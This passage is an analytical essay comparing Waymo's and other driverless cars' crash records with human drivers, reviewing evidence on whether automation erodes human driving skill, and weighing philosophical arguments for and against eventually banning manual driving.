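IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found that Waymo's cars crashed only 35% less often than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 76% in Phoenix and 71% in Los Angeles. Waymo claims 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two figures measure different outcomes, since IIHS also counts crashes without injuries, and Streetsblog USA suggests that inconsistent police reporting may explain IIHS's low figure. Waymo's benchmark is also highest in San Francisco, so the published advantage deserves the most doubt there. In Austin,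 IIHS found a crash rate 4% higher than that of human drivers, but the sample was small.

Insurance claims provide a different kind of check because they come from the injured party, not from the company's description of the crash. Liability claims also reflect the risk to third parties better than crash counts that ignore fault. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on two studies of these claims. In the first, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024) compared claims over 3.8 million Waymo miles with claims against human drivers, matched by postal code. Waymo's rate of property damage claims was 76% lower, and it had no injury claims. Over so few miles, zero claims is still consistent with a true rate of up to about one injury claim per million miles, so the second study, which covered 25 million miles, gives a more reliable estimate. According to Waymo, it found 88% fewer property damage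 claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

The second study also addresses the complaint that Waymo compares new cars with old ones. When it compared Waymo only with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, Waymo's advantage shrank to 86% for property damage and 90% for injuries. Newer cars evidently reduce people's injury claims by about a fifth, but they explain very little of the gap.

### Against a sober, careful driver

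The benchmark is an average that includes drunk drivers, speeders, people on their phones and 17-year-olds. A careful person facing a ban could fairly answer that this average is a poor guide to their own risk. Waymo has a stricter standard, a model of a sober, fully attentive driver like the one in its account of the Santa Monica crash. techyes' *Waymo pitted its autonomous vehicles against a virtual superhuman driver* describes simulated crashes in which the company compared its cars with that model. Calculating a crash rate for such drivers is harder, because nobody records how many miles people drive while sober and fully attentive.

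Still, the published numbers can be pushed towards the sceptic's side to see whether Waymo's advantage survives:

| Change to the comparison | Human injury crashes per million miles | Waymo | Waymo's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 3.77 | 0.67 | 82% |
| Only crashes that police recorded | 2.56 | 0.67 | 74% |
| Sober drivers only | 2.64 | 0.67 | 74% |
| Newer cars only | 3.02 | 0.67 | 78% |
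| Someone aboard every Waymo | 3.77 | 1.05 | 72% |
| All four changes at once | 1.44 | 1.05 | 27% |

The row for sober drivers uses the roughly 30% drop in the American death rate when alcohol-related crashes are left out. The row for newer cars uses the one-fifth figure from the Swiss Re comparison.

The row about empty cars needs explaining because an empty Waymo has no occupants to hurt, which is a real benefit but doesn't show how well it drives. Jang found that 44% of the more severe driverless crashes caused an injury when someone was aboard, compared with 14% when the car was empty and 28% overall. Empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in injury share between driverless and human crashes. If every Waymo had carried someone and crashed just as often, its injury rate would have been about 1.6 times higher. Waymo replies that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard, and that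 its advantage in airbag crashes is the same 82%. That is a good reply, and it suggests that this row is too harsh.

The last row is harsher than the evidence warrants in other ways too. It leaves out real injuries that police did not record, and alcohol plays a much larger part in deaths than in everyday injuries. A sceptic could not reasonably put the advantage much below 27%. For serious crashes, limiting the comparison to sober people driving newer cars would cut the expected number from 58 to about 32, which is still far above Waymo's 3, or the 5 or so it might have had with someone always aboard.

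To match Waymo's published rate, a person would have to be in injury crashes 5.6 times less often than average. Some careful drivers may manage it, but even they get rear-ended. None of these figures can separate how well the cars drive from how well the company maintains them. The human average includes owners who skip brake inspections, and the same people might own driverless cars.

A ban would replace people's trips, and a driverless taxi also drives empty between passengers, so its safety advantage is smaller per trip than per mile. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, puts the empty share at nearly half of Waymo's California miles. If each passenger mile takes two miles of driving, driverless taxis have about 1.3 injury crashes per million passenger miles. That is 64% fewer than people driving directly, rather than the 82% fewer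 per mile driven. Private driverless cars might run empty less often, or more often if owners sent them home to park.

### Tesla, Cruise and the Chinese companies

The evidence above is all about Waymo, because it is the only company that publishes its driverless mileage. The others must report their crashes to NHTSA but not how far they drove, so their crash rates can't be calculated. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, the driverless-taxi company that General Motors has since closed, and 10 for Zoox, which Amazon owns. Those counts don't show which of the two was safer.

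Safety differs between driverless car companies, so one company's record doesn't show how safe the technology is as a whole. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared Waymo and Cruise with human Uber drivers in San Francisco, a better benchmark for a taxi service than the general public. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human drivers' and Cruise's was much higher, though both companies had permission to carry passengers there.

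Even careful readers can mistake Waymo's crash data for the whole industry's, because companies fill in the federal crash form differently. Jang points out that when nobody is at the wheel, Waymo enters "none" in the driver field, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Filtering the 2021 to 2024 reports for "none" returns 456 crashes, 455 of them Waymo's. Without Waymo, driverless cars still rear-ended others far less often than they were rear-ended, at a ratio of 0.14, but the range runs from 0 to 0.45.

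Tesla's evidence is even weaker. Its taxi service began in 2025, after the period covered by the IIHS and Jang comparisons with human drivers, and like the other companies, it doesn't publish driverless mileage as Waymo does. Crash figures for the partial automation in its customers' cars don't show how safe a driverless Tesla is, because they measure the system and the person supervising it together. They also need the same adjustments for road type, location and unreported crashes before they can be compared with Waymo's.

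The safety of the large Chinese fleets, such as Baidu's, is even harder to assess. The American reporting order doesn't cover crashes in China, and crash counts from Wuhan can't be compared directly with those from Phoenix. A fair comparison with human drivers in China would need local police records, mileage data and a benchmark for drivers on the same streets.

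## Do people drive worse as cars take over more of the driving?

Waymo's cars already crash far less often than people do, and that gap doesn't depend on people getting worse at driving. Teoh and colleagues compared the cars with ordinary people driving between 2021 and 2024. But supporters of a ban often predict, as the philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard do, that people will lose their skill as cars do more of the driving. The gap would then grow both because the cars improved and because people drove worse.

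Four different changes could make people more dangerous:

- Drivers could lose a skill they once had because they seldom use it.
- Young people could fail to learn the skill because they drive little or always have help.
- People supervising partial automation could stop paying attention.
- Drivers could take more risks because the car feels safer.

Deskilling means losing a skill or never learning it. Someone who reads messages while the car steers, or who follows too closely because the car has automatic brakes, may be as able a driver as ever, and should drive cautiously again in an older car without these features. A lost skill would not come back with the change of car, at least not in time for the next emergency.

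### What happened to airline pilots

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is mainly about people who run automated factories. Bainbridge argued that engineers automate a task because they think the operator is unreliable, then leave the operator to do whatever they could not automate, which usually includes taking over when something goes wrong. The operator then needs more skill than usual, despite having practised less for months. Bainbridge also thought that the first operators to supervise machines were relying on skills they had learned by doing the work by hand, which "later generations of operators cannot be expected to have".

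Airline pilots have flown with automation for decades, so researchers could test which skills fade. In a 1971 experiment, pilots trained until they were proficient, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. Their hand-eye skills held up well, but their cognitive skills, such as remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and noticing that something was abnormal, had deteriorated significantly.

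*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) looked for the same pattern in airline pilots who flew often but left much of the flying to computers. The researchers tested 16 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. Only two said they ever practised with all the automation off, yet most of the 16 could still fly by hand. On arrival at the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases with everything off and 1 of 48 on autopilot, and the researchers found no significant difference between the conditions.

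The pilots did worse on the thinking tasks. When the researchers took away the navigation computer, the pilots had to use an older method that all of them had learned and none still practised. They missed assigned altitudes in 5 of 32 cases, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet. They also struggled to recognise instrument failures after the researchers secretly switched off the warning system. Their performance was linked to how much their minds wandered while the automation was on. They thought about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time on autopilot and 7% of the time with everything off.

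One result suggests that partial automation can lead to more errors than no automation. During a missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away, the pilots missed the assigned speed in 2 of 32 cases with all automation off, and in 12 of 32 when they steered by hand but left the throttle on automatic.

The finding that hand-eye skills hold up may not apply to every pilot. Casner's 16 pilots were volunteers, who may have been more confident than most. *Flying the Needles* (2016) had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly an instrument approach by hand and concluded that automation erodes fine motor skills.

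Steering and braking are the closest driving equivalent of a pilot's hand-eye skills, and expecting a child to appear from behind a parked SUV is the closest equivalent of the cognitive skills. If drivers follow the pilots' pattern, they will keep the car in its lane long after they have stopped anticipating trouble, and pedestrians depend mostly on that anticipation. But the comparison is loose, because most drivers still do all the thinking on ordinary streets every day, while a pilot can go years without navigating manually. Pilots also get retraining and regular tests, which drivers don't.

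Outside aviation, the evidence that people lose skills when they rely on automation is disputed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a study of doctors looking for precancerous growths. After they got used to AI help, their detection rate in examinations without it fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. But the study covered only 19 doctors, and the patients examined before and after differed enough to account for some of the drop.

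### Skills that drivers say they have lost

Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios (2026), in *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*, interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone about the aids in their cars. Drivers reported getting worse at several things, mostly parking. One man's wife could not reverse into a space properly in a loan car without a camera. These are people's own impressions, and parking has little to do with fatal crashes at 40 mph.

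A more direct test is to have people drive by hand straight after the car has been driving itself. In simulators, drivers who have just taken over respond late and swerve harder, and a longer spell of automation seems to make this worse. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, reports a test with a real car on a test track. Seventeen people followed another car to a roadworks zone four times: twice while driving by hand, once after a short spell of automation and once after a long one. In the automated runs, the car asked them to take over before they reached the roadworks. All of them did so in good time, they began steering at least as early as when driving by hand, and nobody crashed.

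Pipkorn and colleagues saw slightly higher speeds and harder acceleration after automation. They could not tell whether drivers did better on the track than in a simulator because the track was real or because the warning came earlier. None of the 17 drivers crashed, but with so small a group, the true share who would crash could still be as high as about one in six.

Experiments like these measure driving in the minutes after automation, while deskilling would take months or years. In the study that comes closest to showing a lasting change, which Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios review, drivers who had used lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances away from the road after they returned to driving by hand. That is a bad habit rather than a lost ability, but it can still endanger pedestrians.

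The American road death rate has fallen since 2021, while driver aids have become more common. A rapid loss of skill among drivers in general might have raised the rate, so a large decline in skill is unlikely so far. Safer cars and the end of the pandemic's reckless driving could still have hidden a small one.

### Drivers who never learn

Today's drivers learned to drive when cars did little for them, just as Bainbridge's operators learned to run their plants by hand. Tests on these drivers can't show how people will drive if they have had automatic parking and lane centring since their first lesson. In *Driving Into the Future* (2020), the psychologist Peter Hancock predicts that people will largely forget how to drive as each generation grows up with less experience of it, and sees early signs of this in who owns and uses cars. But the great majority of Americans old enough to drive still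 have a licence.

PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) gives some idea of how much inexperience worsens driving. PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool their data, examined cars of model years 2015 to 2023 in police-reported crashes in 16 states. The researchers counted how often drivers of each age ran into the vehicle ahead and how often another vehicle hit them from behind. How often drivers are hit from behind depends mostly on how much they are on the road, so dividing the first count by the second gives a rough measure of how well each group drives. The table also gives the share of struck cars that had automatic emergency braking and how much that feature reduces crashes into the vehicle ahead.

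| Driver's age | Times they hit the vehicle ahead, per 100 times hit from behind | Cars with automatic braking | Reduction from automatic braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14–24 | 139 | 34% | 52% |
| 25–34 | 83 | 35% | 50% |
| 35–54 | 52 | 39% | 50% |
| 55–64 | 44 | 39% | 50% |
| 65–74 | 47 | 43% | 42% |
| 75 and over | 72 | 45% | 35% |

(The 50% is a single estimate for everyone from 25 to 64.)

By this measure, the youngest drivers are about three times as dangerous as those aged 55 to 64. The gap could reflect age, inexperience or both, because most people under 25 are also new to driving. Comparing people of the same age who got their licences at different times would separate these effects. If inexperience accounts for much of the gap, people who drive very little could go on driving like beginners into their thirties.

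They would also be on the road less. Take someone who drives 2,000 miles a year at three times the average death rate:

2,000 × 3.30 ÷ 100,000,000 ≈ 0.00007 deaths a year

An average driver adds about 0.00015 expected deaths per year, so the occasional driver is far more dangerous per mile but less than half as dangerous per year. There is strong reason to worry about each trip made by a generation that never learns to drive well, but that generation might still kill fewer people than its parents did.

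### Watching a car that drives itself

The evidence for inattention is the strongest of the four, at least in the laboratory. Bainbridge cited experiments from 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep watching a screen on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Drivers using partial automation have to do much the same thing on a motorway.

*Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a simulator experiment at Macquarie University in Australia. People travelled about six kilometres with or without automation and met hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a sign. With automation on, they took longer to recognise the hazards but rated their own awareness higher. This is worse than slowness alone, because a driver who feels alert has no reason to try harder. One of the researchers said that a pilot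 may have several minutes to understand a problem and take control, while a driver has seconds. A car at 70 mph travels about 100 feet per second.

Drivers on real roads also let their attention wander. According to Slashdot's *Are 'Advanced Driver Assistance Systems' Making Us Worse Drivers?*, the American motoring association AAA found that the odds of drivers doing something else at the wheel were 50% higher with driver assistance on than when the same drivers had it off. For tasks that took their eyes or hands away from driving, the odds were 80% higher. Some of the increase may be due to drivers switching the system on because they already want to do something else, such as send a message.

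Better systems would check that the driver is watching. In IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), only one of 14 systems earned an acceptable rating for keeping drivers attentive, and 11 were rated poor. Drivers can also look away because they have lost track of what the car is doing. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes how Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach who had used Tesla's partial automation for years, assumed the system was on, bent down to pick up a phone and veered into oncoming traffic.

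Despite this inattention, insurers' data don't show that cars with partial automation crash more or less often. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's property than Rogues without them. Adding ProPILOT Assist, Nissan's partial automation, made no further difference. BMW's system also made no further difference in cars that already had the other aids.

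*Convenience or safety system?* (Cicchino, 2024) found that on motorways and similar roads, Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist ran into the back of other vehicles 26% less often than Rogues with automatic braking alone. But the difference was larger, at 43%, on roads with limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers rarely have the system on, so something else about those cars or their owners must explain much of the gap. Headlights are one possible explanation, because the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good ones.

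The president of IIHS concluded that partial automation is "a convenience feature like power windows or heated seats". That is a fair reading of these data, but neither the insurers nor Cicchino knew whether the system was on at the time of a crash. Most drivers use it only occasionally, so a real danger while it is on could be hidden among all the miles driven without it. The cars were also from model years 2013 to 2019, and newer systems do more. National records won't settle the question soon, because only one national rule requires companies to report crashes of vehicles with driving automation, as IIHS (2026) noted in a letter to NHTSA.

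The inattention that comes from watching a machine drive is a poor argument for banning human driving itself, because it doesn't affect someone driving an ordinary car by hand.

### Taking more risks in a safer car

Drivers may use up some of the safety a car offers by driving faster, following more closely or paying less attention, which researchers call risk compensation. Fred Mannering gave himself as an example in a 2024 talk, *Perspectives on highway safety*. He owns eight cars, built between the 1960s and 2020, and said he drives the newer ones no faster but fiddles with the music much more.

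Studies of the effect have had mixed results. In Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios's review, one study found that drivers with anti-lock brakes left less space in front, as risk compensation predicts. Another found that drivers using adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead, did not change their speed or following distance.

Mannering's more worrying point is that a driver who takes more risks in a car full of airbags passes part of the danger on to pedestrians and people in older cars. Mannering also expects people to adapt to how predictably driverless cars behave, and then to carry habits that are harmless around those cars into traffic with human drivers. This is still a prediction, but if it came true, driverless cars would make human drivers more dangerous even if nobody lost any skill.

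### How much the aids make up for

Crash rates for cars with automatic emergency braking already reflect any extra risks drivers take because they have it, at least for the kind of crash it is meant to prevent. PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) found that cars with the feature ran into the vehicle ahead 49% less often than cars without it. The reduction was 46% for model years 2015–2017 and 52% for 2021–2023.

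If an aid prevents a share r of crashes, a driver would have to become 1 ÷ (1 − r) times as likely to get into situations that would cause a crash without the aid to cancel its benefit. For automatic braking and serious crashes, r is 0.42, so the driver would have to become 1.72 times as likely to do so.

| Aid | Crashes it targets | Reduction, all crashes | Reduction, fatal or serious | How much worse a driver could get |
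|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49% | 42% | 72% |
| Pedestrian automatic braking | Hitting someone on foot or on a bicycle | 8.5% | 10% | 11% |
| Lane warning, keeping and centring | Running off the road alone | 4% | 12% | 14% |

(The last column uses the reduction in fatal or serious crashes. For pedestrian braking, "all crashes" means those with at least a possible injury.)

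Driver aids prevent enough rear-end crashes that drivers could get much worse before the benefit disappeared. The aids prevent far fewer pedestrian crashes, so even a small decline in driving skill could cancel that benefit. Its size is also uncertain, with a 95% range of 1.5% to 18% for the reduction in serious pedestrian crashes. People outside vehicles matter most to the moral argument for a ban, but current aids protect them least.

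Drivers can switch some aids off. *New IAG study* (Hines 2026) reports that the Australian insurer IAG found 60% of drivers disable safety systems, but IIHS says that most people who use features such as automatic braking leave them on all the time. The Australian drivers may mostly be turning off warning sounds. The PARTS percentages count every car built with the feature, whether or not its driver had turned it off, so the aids presumably work better when left on than the table suggests.

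The oldest drivers gain the least from automatic braking, at 35% for those aged 75 and over, and PARTS does not know why. The feature is close to universal on new cars. IIHS-HLDI reports that carmakers reached the last milestone of a voluntary pledge to install it in 2026. Human drivers will therefore keep getting safer for years as old cars leave the road, unless their driving worsens fast enough to cancel the gain.

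### Who goes on driving

The average human driver could also get worse without any individual changing at all. Suppose there are ten drivers. Nine are careful and have a risk of 1 each, and one is reckless and has a risk of 7. The total is 16 and the average is 1.6. Now some of them switch to driverless cars (whose own risk the example leaves out):

| Who switches | Drivers left | Their total risk | Their average risk |
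|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 10 | 16 | 1.6 |
| The reckless driver | 9 | 9 | 1.0 |
| Three careful drivers | 7 | 13 | 1.9 |

If the reckless driver stops driving first, the remaining drivers look much better than before. If three careful drivers stop first, the rest look worse, and someone comparing crash rates from year to year could easily mistake the change for deskilling. The order affects the case for a ban just as much. In the second row of the table, a ban would stop nine harmless people from driving to remove a risk of 1 each. In the last row, it would remove nearly twice as much risk per person, but more than half of the total would come from one driver whom the police should have stopped anyway.

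Evidence from earlier safety features suggests that careful drivers adopt them first. Mannering cites IIHS estimates of how much side airbags reduce deaths, which fell from 45% in 2004 to 37% in 2006, 31% in 2008 and 25% in 2010. The airbags presumably did not get worse. Mannering attributes the decline to the safest drivers buying them first, so that the early estimates included the effect of those drivers' caution. The age table above is consistent with this, since drivers under 25, the most dangerous group, were the least likely to be in a car with automatic braking.

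Young people mostly don't buy expensive new cars, however, and nobody has to buy a driverless taxi to ride in one. These taxis might appeal most to people who have been drinking, or who know they drive badly. Carscoops mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night and credits the car with saving a pedestrian, but she is one person, and she still has to supervise the car. Airbag buyers and Tesla owners are not a good guide to who will give up driving altogether, which may differ between a city with cheap driverless taxis and a suburb where people have to buy the car.

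### How much a ban depends on people getting worse

The evidence that drivers are losing skill is weak. It consists of drivers' own reports about parking, a few habits that persist after they stop using the automation, and an analogy with pilots, who keep most of their hand-flying skills but lose some of their judgement. There is much better evidence that drivers pay less attention during partial automation, but inattention isn't deskilling, and it hasn't produced a visible rise in crashes. Bainbridge's argument suggests that the serious damage will appear in the generation that grows up with the technology, which nobody can test yet.

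Once machines drive well, a small decline in human driving would add about as much to the case for a ban as a large improvement in the machines. In the earlier example, halving the machines' invented death rate from 0.20 to 0.10 per 100 million miles raised the deaths they could prevent from 0.90 to 1.00. If the machines' rate stayed at 0.20 but people became 10% worse, the human rate would rise from 1.10 to 1.21 and the preventable deaths to 1.01.

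The case for a ban also weakens when human driving becomes less deadly. In 2021, when the human rate was 1.38 deaths per 100 million miles, machines with a rate of 0.20 could have prevented 1.18 of those deaths. By 2025 the human rate had fallen to 1.10, which reduced the preventable deaths to 0.90, about a quarter fewer. So far, that fall has weakened the case for a ban more than any decline in driving skill that researchers have found has strengthened it.

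## Is it wrong to drive yourself when a machine would be safer?

The evidence that drivers are losing their skill is weak, so supporters of a ban need a reason to object to people who drive as well as they ever did. Some philosophers think the arrival of a safer alternative is one. In *Choosing Less Harmful Alternatives*, Turner (2025) distinguishes practices that are always wrong, such as torture for fun, from practices that become wrong only when a less harmful substitute appears. Turner's example is surgery without anaesthetic, which became wrong around the 1840s, once surgeons could get ether and chloroform.

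Human driving may become wrong in the same way, but the surgeon's patient was certain to suffer, while most drivers never seriously hurt anyone. Much of the dispute is about whether such a small risk can make an act wrong.

### The driver as a drunk robot

Sparrow and Howard (2017), in *When human beings are like drunk robots*, start from the idea that people may have a right to risk their own lives but have a much weaker right to endanger others without their consent. They are tempted to say that the right to endanger others does not exist at all, but hold back because every driver endangers other people and the law has always allowed it.

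The public does object to some dangers, though. Sparrow and Howard point to strong support for drunk-driving laws and growing support for laws against passive smoking. In their view, people resent a danger that isn't necessary for the benefits of driving, which are transport and convenience. Once a driverless car provides those benefits more safely, the extra danger from a human driver becomes unnecessary. The driver becomes "the moral equivalent of a drunk robot", since taking the wheel impairs the car's driving roughly as alcohol impairs a person's.

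They add that selling driverless cars is unethical until the cars are safer than human drivers, and that driving by hand should be illegal after that. This leaves no period in which people may choose between driving and being driven. They mean cars that can handle both cities and sealed country roads, which Waymo has not yet shown its cars can do.

Public resentment is mixed evidence for a moral claim. The same public tolerates speed limits higher than the safest ones, as Sparrow and Howard admit, and has never demanded devices that stop cars from speeding. They reply that drivers see a speed limiter as a restriction and will see a driverless car as an improvement, so people who refuse one will get less sympathy. This prediction may be right, but it doesn't show that refusing is wrong.

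### A principle about riskier means

Bhargava and Berkey (2024), in *Autonomous Vehicles and the Ethics of Driving*, try to supply the missing argument. They set four conditions:

1. People can get driverless cars as easily as manually driven ones.
2. The two cost about the same.
3. Driverless cars serve people's purposes about as well and as reliably.
4. Driverless cars impose less risk of death and injury on others.

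They combine these with the principle that if two ways of reaching the same goal are equally available and about equally effective and costly, a person must not choose the one that puts others at significantly higher risk of death or injury. When all four conditions hold, driving by hand is the riskier way, so it is wrong.

Bhargava and Berkey support the principle mainly by pointing to drunk driving, which almost everyone thinks is wrong. Someone who has been drinking may have to find a sober driver or wait for hours, and we expect them to put up with that. Bhargava and Berkey think the best explanation is a slightly stronger principle, that people must choose the safer way even when it is modestly more burdensome for them. The stronger principle implies the weaker one, which is all they need. Riding in a driverless car should also be less trouble than staying sober, because the car still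 leaves whenever its passenger wants.

The gap in risk is far larger for drunk driving, however. Drunk drivers are involved in 30% of American road deaths. If they drive 2% of all miles (an assumed share), their miles are about 20 times as deadly as everyone else's. People are in only about 5.6 times as many injury crashes per mile as Waymo's cars. Bhargava and Berkey accept that the two gaps may differ in size, but their argument rests on how little the driver would lose by switching to a self-driving car.

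They also count an extra risk of 5% or 10% as "significantly higher" when it is imposed on a large population. At the 2025 American death rate, an average driver who became 5% safer would prevent one death in about 130,000 years of driving. If every driver did the same, that would prevent about 1,800 deaths a year. Much of the disagreement with their critics is about whether to judge the 5% by one driver's small effect or by the combined effect of all drivers.

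### Who would be doing wrong, and when

The four conditions do not hold for most trips today. Bhargava and Berkey mean level 5 cars, but the driverless cars now in service are level 4 and run in a limited number of cities.

Still, they judge each trip and each person separately, so the duty would take effect gradually. If a company rents out driverless and manually driven cars at the same price, a customer going on a road trip must take the driverless one. An extra five dollars might be a modest cost on a long journey but not on a trip to the supermarket, and an extra 25% is harder for a poor person to pay than for a rich one. People who already own a car can often keep driving it, because switching would cost them much more. But someone who wrongly buys a manually driven car can't use the money they spent as an excuse for driving it.

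A driverless car can't provide the pleasure of driving. Bhargava and Berkey consider this a modest loss at most, and compare it to the pleasure a drunk driver would have missed by staying sober. People could still drive for fun on private roads and race tracks. Bhargava and Berkey also accept that, by the same standard, driving on public roads purely for pleasure is often wrong already.

The principle allows some other choices that endanger people. A large SUV can carry more than a small car and protects its occupants better, so the two are not equally good for the driver. Buses and trains are less private and flexible than a car, so Bhargava and Berkey do not require people to use them. But they think it would be wrong to drive a Hummer among pedestrians, on a street with almost no other traffic, when a smaller car would do.

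Speed is a harder case. A ten-mile trip takes ten minutes at 60 mph and about 55 seconds longer at 55 mph, which most people would call a modest sacrifice. If the lower speed is significantly safer for others, the stronger principle implies that driving at 60 mph is wrong even where that is the limit. Anyone who accepts the principle must then think that ordinary driving is full of small wrongs, and finding that absurd is a reason to doubt the principle.

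### From a wrong to a ban

Many wrong acts are legal, so Bhargava and Berkey argue separately for a ban on making, selling and buying new manually driven cars for public roads. They compare it to compulsory vaccination. A vaccinated person is less likely to infect others, and some diseases stop spreading only when 90% to 95% of people are vaccinated. They expect the benefits of driverless cars to grow similarly as more people use them, because the cars can communicate and coordinate with each other. They cite estimates that driverless cars would save 1,100 American lives a year if they made up 10% of cars, 9,600 at 50% and 21,700 at 90%. That is about 110 lives for each of the first ten percentage points, and about 300 for each point between 50% and 90%.

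Waymo's record doesn't fit this pattern well. Its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, even though nearly every car around them has a human driver. If cars with an 80% lower death rate drove 10% of American miles, they would save about 2,900 lives a year, compared with 1,100 in the estimate. Waymo's record is still too short to confirm an 80% lower death rate. People do cause rear-end crashes with driverless cars, which supports a weaker version of the comparison, because each person who stops driving also protects people riding in those cars.

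Bhargava and Berkey think a ban would be easier to justify than compulsory vaccination. A vaccine carries a small medical risk of its own, and a law requiring it interferes with people's bodies. They say a ban on manually driven cars would not touch anyone's body and would only reduce a risk that passengers already face. They are right about bodies, but automated cars also bring a risk that human drivers don't pose. In 2025 a single software release gave Waymo's cars the same school-bus fault at once.

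Even with all four conditions met, they would not ban human driving immediately. Most people couldn't afford to replace their cars right away, and many live where public transport is poor. Scrapping working cars would also harm the environment, because factories would have to build more replacements. So they would end sales of new manually driven cars but let people keep buying and driving used ones for a while. But if driverless rides cost no more than keeping an old car, their argument would support an immediate ban on driving.

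Sparrow and Howard also expect a transition, but mostly for political reasons. The average American car was 11.4 years old when they wrote, and some owners are attached to their cars. They expect laws that either require new cars to be driverless, with no option to take over, or forbid people from taking over cars that can drive themselves. They regret the delay because they think driverless cars would be much safer if they didn't have to predict what human drivers will do.

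### Why a small risk still counts

One common defence of driving is that each driver's danger to others is too small to matter. In *Should Manual Driving be (Eventually) Outlawed?*, Müller and Gogoll (2020) reject this defence using a thought experiment about a hand grenade, adapted from the philosopher Jason Brennan's work on vaccination.

An average American driver has between a 1 in 30,000 and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of killing someone who did not choose to ride with them. Suppose your neighbour throws a hand grenade into the street once a year for fun, with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing someone. You would not accept this, however small the chance. But you probably accept a neighbour who drives, so the size of the risk can't be what makes driving acceptable.

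Müller and Gogoll conclude that people accept risks of this size only when they get some compensation. On the road, the compensation is presumably mutual, since people who face danger from other drivers also get to drive, ride as passengers and have goods delivered. They get nothing in return for the risk from the grenade. This also helps explain why most countries forbid drunk driving and reckless speeding, which add danger without giving anyone else more in return.

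Driverless cars would weaken this bargain. If they gave everyone the same mobility with less danger, anyone who insisted on driving would be asking others to accept extra danger for no benefit. Müller and Gogoll therefore favour a ban once driverless cars are significantly safer, though they also propose a way for enthusiasts to keep driving.

The bargain is already unfair to some people, such as those who walk because they can't afford a car, since they face the danger but get less in return. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (2022) raises the further concern that drivers expose other people to danger at their own discretion, and treats this as a reason against everyday driving that the benefits often outweigh. Driverless cars would not remove that concern entirely, because pedestrians would then depend on decisions made by the companies that run the cars.

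### Ratoff's reply

In 2022 the philosopher William Ratoff argued that the state has no right to make people use driverless cars. Ratoff allows that people might have a moral duty to use them. The argument is about the law, and it relies on John Stuart Mill's harm principle, which says that the state may restrict what people do only to prevent harm to others. Ratoff takes "harm" to mean a violation of someone's rights. A divorce can cause great suffering, for example, but the state should not forbid it on those grounds. The argument has three steps:

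1. The state may forbid an activity only if it violates other people's rights.
2. People who drive themselves instead of using a driverless car do not violate anyone's rights.
3. So the state may not require people to use driverless cars.

Sparrow and Howard would reject the second step, because they think people have a right not to face unnecessary risks. Ratoff agrees, since such a right explains why it is wrong to speed out of control through a residential neighbourhood, but argues that it can't cover every unnecessary risk. A runner on the pavement might knock someone over and kill them, and could avoid that risk by using a treadmill at home. Nobody thinks the runner violates anyone's rights, so Ratoff concludes that the right covers only significant unnecessary risks.

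Ratoff then compares two kinds of driving. Let X be the danger that a drive poses to others, and Y the smaller danger that a driverless car would pose on the same trip. Someone who goes for a drive for fun, instead of staying at home and watching television, adds X. Someone who drives to work instead of taking a driverless car adds only the difference:

X − Y < X

So if driving to work violated other people's rights, driving for fun would violate them too. Ratoff thinks driving for fun obviously doesn't, and concludes that driving to work doesn't either.

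### Does the comparison hold?

The arithmetic is correct, so Ratoff's opponents have to challenge something else. Bhargava and Berkey would deny that driving for fun is harmless, since they think it is often wrong. Most people probably agree with Ratoff about an ordinary Sunday drive, but Bhargava and Berkey think this only shows that people don't take the risk to others seriously enough.

Ratoff calls a risk unnecessary if another activity would provide the same benefits without it. By this definition, the risk of a Sunday drive isn't unnecessary for someone who loves driving, because watching television doesn't provide the same pleasure. The extra risk of driving to work is unnecessary, though, for someone who finds driving a chore. The comparison with television works only if one pleasure is as good as another, which a driving enthusiast is unlikely to accept.

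Ratoff also misstates the death rate. Ratoff cites 32,675 deaths over 3,026 billion vehicle miles in 2014 and reports this as one death per 1.08 million miles. The correct rate is 1.08 deaths per 100 million miles, or one per 93 million miles. The mistake makes driving look about 86 times as deadly as it is, so correcting it helps Ratoff's argument. At the mistaken rate, a 3,000-mile road trip would have a 1 in 360 chance of causing a death, which is hard to call "minute", as Ratoff does. At the correct rate, the chance is about 1 in 31,000. The correction doesn't change the number of people who died or the comparison between X and X − Y, which is the same at any death rate.

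Road trips raise a different problem for Ratoff, who says that even driving across the country violates nobody's rights but that drunk driving does, because drunk driving adds much more risk. The table shows how much each of four choices raises the chance of a death. It uses the 2024 American death rate, the assumption that drunk drivers cover 2% of miles, and an invented rate for machines of 0.20 deaths per 100 million miles. It counts all deaths, including the driver's.

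| Choice | Alternative | Extra chance of a death |
|---|---|---|
| Drive 10 miles sober | Take a driverless car | 1 in 15 million |
| Drive 10 miles sober for fun | Stay at home | 1 in 12 million |
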